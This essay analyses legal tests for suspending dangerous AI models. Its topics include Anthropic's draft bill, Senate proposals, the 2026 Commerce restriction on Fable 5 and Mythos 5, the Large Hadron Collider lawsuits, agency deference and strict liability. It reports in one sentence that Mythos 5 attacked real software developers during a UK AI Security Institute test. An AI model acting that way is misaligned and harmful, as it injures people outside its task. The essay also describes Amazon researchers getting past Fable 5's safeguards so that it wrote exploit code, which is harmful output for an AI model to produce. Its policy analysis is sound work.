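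For a ban on systems that might kill many people, the word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle than the death toll. The reviewer estimates the chance of a disaster in any given month at about 1 in 12,000, so a judge could reasonably say that nothing is imminent. The government's lawyer might reply that the risk is imminent even if the disaster isn't, because the public is exposed to it from the day the model goes on sale. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make that reply easier because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending" (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

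Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode. He points out that under the draft bill the Commerce Department would also have to explain why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not have to defer to its findings. The judge would have to weigh the harm that a suspension does to the developer, but the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Calvin thinks courts could block a dangerous model more easily under existing law. Eight states have sued OpenAI and asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

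Anthropic's best argument is that a government could abuse the power to halt a model. An official who can halt a model on suspicion could use the threat to punish a company for its politics or to win concessions on something else. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, prefers the FRONTIER Act but grants that someone who takes safety seriously might still want weaker emergency powers if they distrust the executive branch. Anthropic has reason to distrust it, because the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

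The rule would probably err by letting dangerous models through, because the government has to prove the danger but knows less about the model than the developer does. The developer would choose and pay the evaluator, and Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that this evaluator would probably be the government's only source inside the company. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, compared the government's power to emergency action against workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answers that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake about frontier AI may be irreversible. Cimino also accepted that the bar must not be so high that the power is never used, and said Anthropic was open to changing the thresholds.

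Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the June proposal on which the company based the bill, lists a compromise in which an agency could impose a temporary remedy when a catastrophic risk is imminent. The remedy would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another option in the framework would let the agency act only on specified grounds, such as a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on the agency's own assessment of risk. In the invented case, the agency could then act on the reviewer's estimate if the reviewer was the official evaluator, but not if the reviewer was a university professor with the same evidence.

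### Blocking first and arguing later

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different arrangement in September 2026. Under a draft, the government could stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. Sources told Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) that no other AI safety bill stood a chance before 2027.

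In the invented case, the model would stay off the market while the two sides argued. That is the right default if a few weeks' delay does far less harm than a disaster would, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards. But a company can lose a lot in those weeks, and if it gives in to avoid the loss, no judge will examine the government's evidence. The outcome would also depend heavily on who had to prove what in court, which none of the reports makes clear.

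### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has already tried blocking first, without a law written for that purpose. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to withhold both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone.

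The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* reports, from a single unnamed source, that Amazon's chief executive was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week. Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to a Reuters account of the letter in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

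Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but denied that it mattered. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter contained no specifics and officials had described the technique only verbally. It later tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, and reported that many could find the same flaws and all could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

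Others doubted that the order was legal. Export-control specialists told Reuters that customers use these models over the internet, which the export regulations do not cover. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. A senior official defended the order by accusing Anthropic of "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). That accusation is a reason to distrust the company, but it doesn't show how dangerous the officials thought the models were.

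The dispute ended in negotiation, without a court ruling. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restriction. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable,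 Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That sounds like a licensing system that Congress has never enacted.

No published account gives either side's estimate of the probability of harm. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes the risk in Lutnick's letter as "unacceptable". Anthropic called Fable's risks "comparable" to those of models already in use. The 99% figure is one filter's success rate against one technique, and nobody converted it into a probability that anyone would be hurt.

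For almost three weeks, Anthropic in effect bore the burden of proof, because the models stayed restricted until it satisfied the officials. It protested that recalling products over one narrow jailbreak was a standard that would stop nearly all new frontier models. That seems right, since no developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak. With a numerical limit, the officials would at least have had to decide how many failures they could tolerate.

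Judging by the public accounts, both sides also argued about only one of two dangers, that people might misuse the models. The other is that a model might itself cause harm. In July, after the restriction had ended, Mythos 5 attacked real software developers during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

### Waiting for scientists to agree

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supported the project. Under this test, neither a company nor an official would make the decision. The statement concerns development, but legislators could apply the same test to deployment.

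A scientific consensus is harder to manufacture than a single favourable report, because a developer can hire one optimistic reviewer but would struggle to win over most of a field. It also seems reasonable that, before a technology that might kill everyone is deployed, the people who understand it best should agree that it won't.

But the statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus has to be, whose opinion counts or who announces that it exists. One way to set a threshold is to average the experts' estimates, giving each equal weight. If every expert accepts either the developer's estimate or the reviewer's, the average falls below 1 in 10,000 once about 91% of them side with the developer. Requiring unanimity would be stricter, but would let one stubborn dissenter block a safe model forever. Experts could also wrongly approve a dangerous model, because scientists who share a mistaken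 assumption, or an employer, can agree on something false.

Present evidence suggests that experts are far from a consensus about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise, eight weeks of discussion hardly changed either side's views. A consensus test would therefore bar superintelligence for as long as experts disagreed, which is what many of the signatories want.

### What courts did about the Large Hadron Collider

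Physicists did come close to a consensus about another machine that a few people thought might end the world, the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, switched it on near Geneva in 2008. Opponents feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes that would grow until they swallowed the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

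CERN published safety reports in 2003 and 2008. Their main argument was that cosmic rays, many with more energy than the collider can produce, have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Critics replied that whatever a cosmic ray creates would usually fly through the planet at nearly the speed of light, while a black hole created by a head-on collision in the collider might move slowly enough for the Earth to trap it. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes, and that astronomers can see very old stars of these kinds that are still intact.

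CERN employed most of the people who wrote the 2008 report, and the outside physicists who reviewed it sat on CERN's scientific committee. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson objected that people with a professional stake in the collider had judged whether it was safe. He also traced how the safety argument had changed. Physicists first thought that no collider could make a black hole. When new theories implied that this one might, they argued that any black hole would evaporate at once, and later that it would be harmless even if it didn't. The last argument is much the strongest because it doesn't depend on evaporation, which nobody has observed. But the earlier arguments had also seemed sufficient to the people who made them, and the correction for flawed arguments is meant to cover this kind of error.

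The courts never decided whether the Large Hadron Collider was safe. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the United States from taking part in the project until it had completed an environmental review. The judge dismissed the case because the American contribution, less than a tenth of the construction cost, was too small to make the collider a "major federal action" under the environmental law. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 for different reasons. It held that a "speculative fear of future harm" did not entitle Wagner to sue, and that the American government did not control the collider, so an order against the government would not prevent the disaster he feared.

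European courts were no more willing to estimate the risk. In August 2008, the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to halt the collider, which then went ahead. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in 2010 because the complainant had not given a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. The court held that a general distrust of established physics was not enough, and that the size of the feared harm did not excuse her from explaining how it might happen. The burden of proof therefore fell on the objectors.

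A deployment ban would remove some of these ways to avoid a ruling. It would give a regulator the right to sue and a legal limit to enforce, so a judge could not dismiss the case for lack of an applicable American law. The judge would still understand AI no better than the judges in Hawaii and Germany understood black holes. Johnson suggests that courts in this position examine the people behind an estimate, including what they stood to lose and how well their earlier arguments had held up. A judge can do that without knowing physics. This approach would also suit the invented case, where the developer profits if the court accepts its estimate.

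The comparison between the collider and advanced AI is limited. Collisions similar to the collider's had already happened many times in nature, and the survival of old neutron stars was evidence that they were safe. No natural process has been running advanced AI models for billions of years, so a developer cannot offer a judge evidence that persuasive.

### How far judges defer to an agency

American judges are more willing to rule when an agency has made the prediction first, because they then only have to decide whether the agency acted reasonably. The leading case is *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. Environmental groups argued that the assumption ignored serious uncertainty. The Supreme Court upheld it without dissent. Justice Sandra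 Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science, a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

Suppose an AI regulator adopted the reviewer's estimate and barred the model. A court that followed *Baltimore Gas* would ask whether the regulator had considered the developer's evidence and explained its choice, not whether 1 in 1,000 was correct. The same court would probably also have upheld a decision to adopt the developer's estimate, so the regulator's decision would usually settle the dispute. Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's bill gives the agency no deference is therefore as important as his complaint about the threshold. Without deference, a judge would have to choose between the two experts afresh.

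Courts don't always defer to agencies. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the agency had not shown that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. Under the main opinion, the agency had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. The opinion gave two examples as guides. A 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant. These are risks to one person, so they don't translate directly into a limit on mass death. Still, the justices were willing to discuss a legal test in terms of probabilities, though they left a millionfold gap between their examples.

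A 2024 decision, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, requires judges to interpret laws for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reading. If Congress banned "unreasonable" risks, a judge might defer to the regulator's estimate that a system's risk was 1 in 1,000 but disagree that this was unreasonable. If the law set a numerical limit instead, the judge would have much less to interpret.

### Letting the developer pay for the harm

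Officials could also avoid choosing between the estimates by letting the developer deploy and making it pay for any harm that results. At $10 million a life, a developer that privately believed the reviewer's figure would expect to pay an average of $10 million a year, so it would have a reason to improve its safeguards, whatever it told the public.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, developed this idea in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to hold developers strictly liable for harm from dangerous AI. Victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm, but they would not have to prove carelessness, and nobody would have to establish how likely the harm had been beforehand.

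One objection to relying on liability is that nobody can collect damages after a large enough disaster. The company might be bankrupt, or the victims, judges and lawyers might all be dead. A developer has no financial reason to care about losses beyond the value of everything it owns, and neither does an insurer. Compulsory insurance, which Weil also proposes, therefore raises the limit but doesn't remove it. When private insurers would not cover the worst nuclear accidents, Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957.

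Weil's answer is to charge for the uncollectable disasters in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. If a model causes a modest accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add the expected harm from the disasters that nobody could pay for:

Punitive damages = (chance of the uncollectable disaster × its harm) ÷ chance of the smaller accident

Suppose the disaster in the invented case would kill 10 million people instead of 1,000, causing $100 trillion of harm, and the same model has a 1 in 10 chance per year of causing an accident that kills five. If the disaster's annual probability is 1 in 100,000, as the developer estimates, its expected harm is $1 billion a year, so the punitive damages for the smaller accident should be $10 billion. With the reviewer's estimate of 1 in 1,000, they should be $1 trillion. The court would still have to choose between the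 two estimates, but it would at least have a real accident to examine.

Courts could not award either sum without a change in the law. Ordinary compensation for the five deaths would be about $50 million, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Punitive damages also usually require proof of malice or recklessness, and a developer that sincerely believed its estimate might have shown neither. The method also works only if a smaller accident comes first, because a developer whose first serious failure kills 10 million people will have paid nothing for the risk beforehand.

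Liability is more convincing for disasters that a company could survive. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so it could probably pay $10 billion for a disaster that killed 1,000 people. The prospect of paying that much should make it careful. But liability, like Learned Hand's test, could allow a deployment that the invented law forbids if the model earned enough to cover the expected damages.
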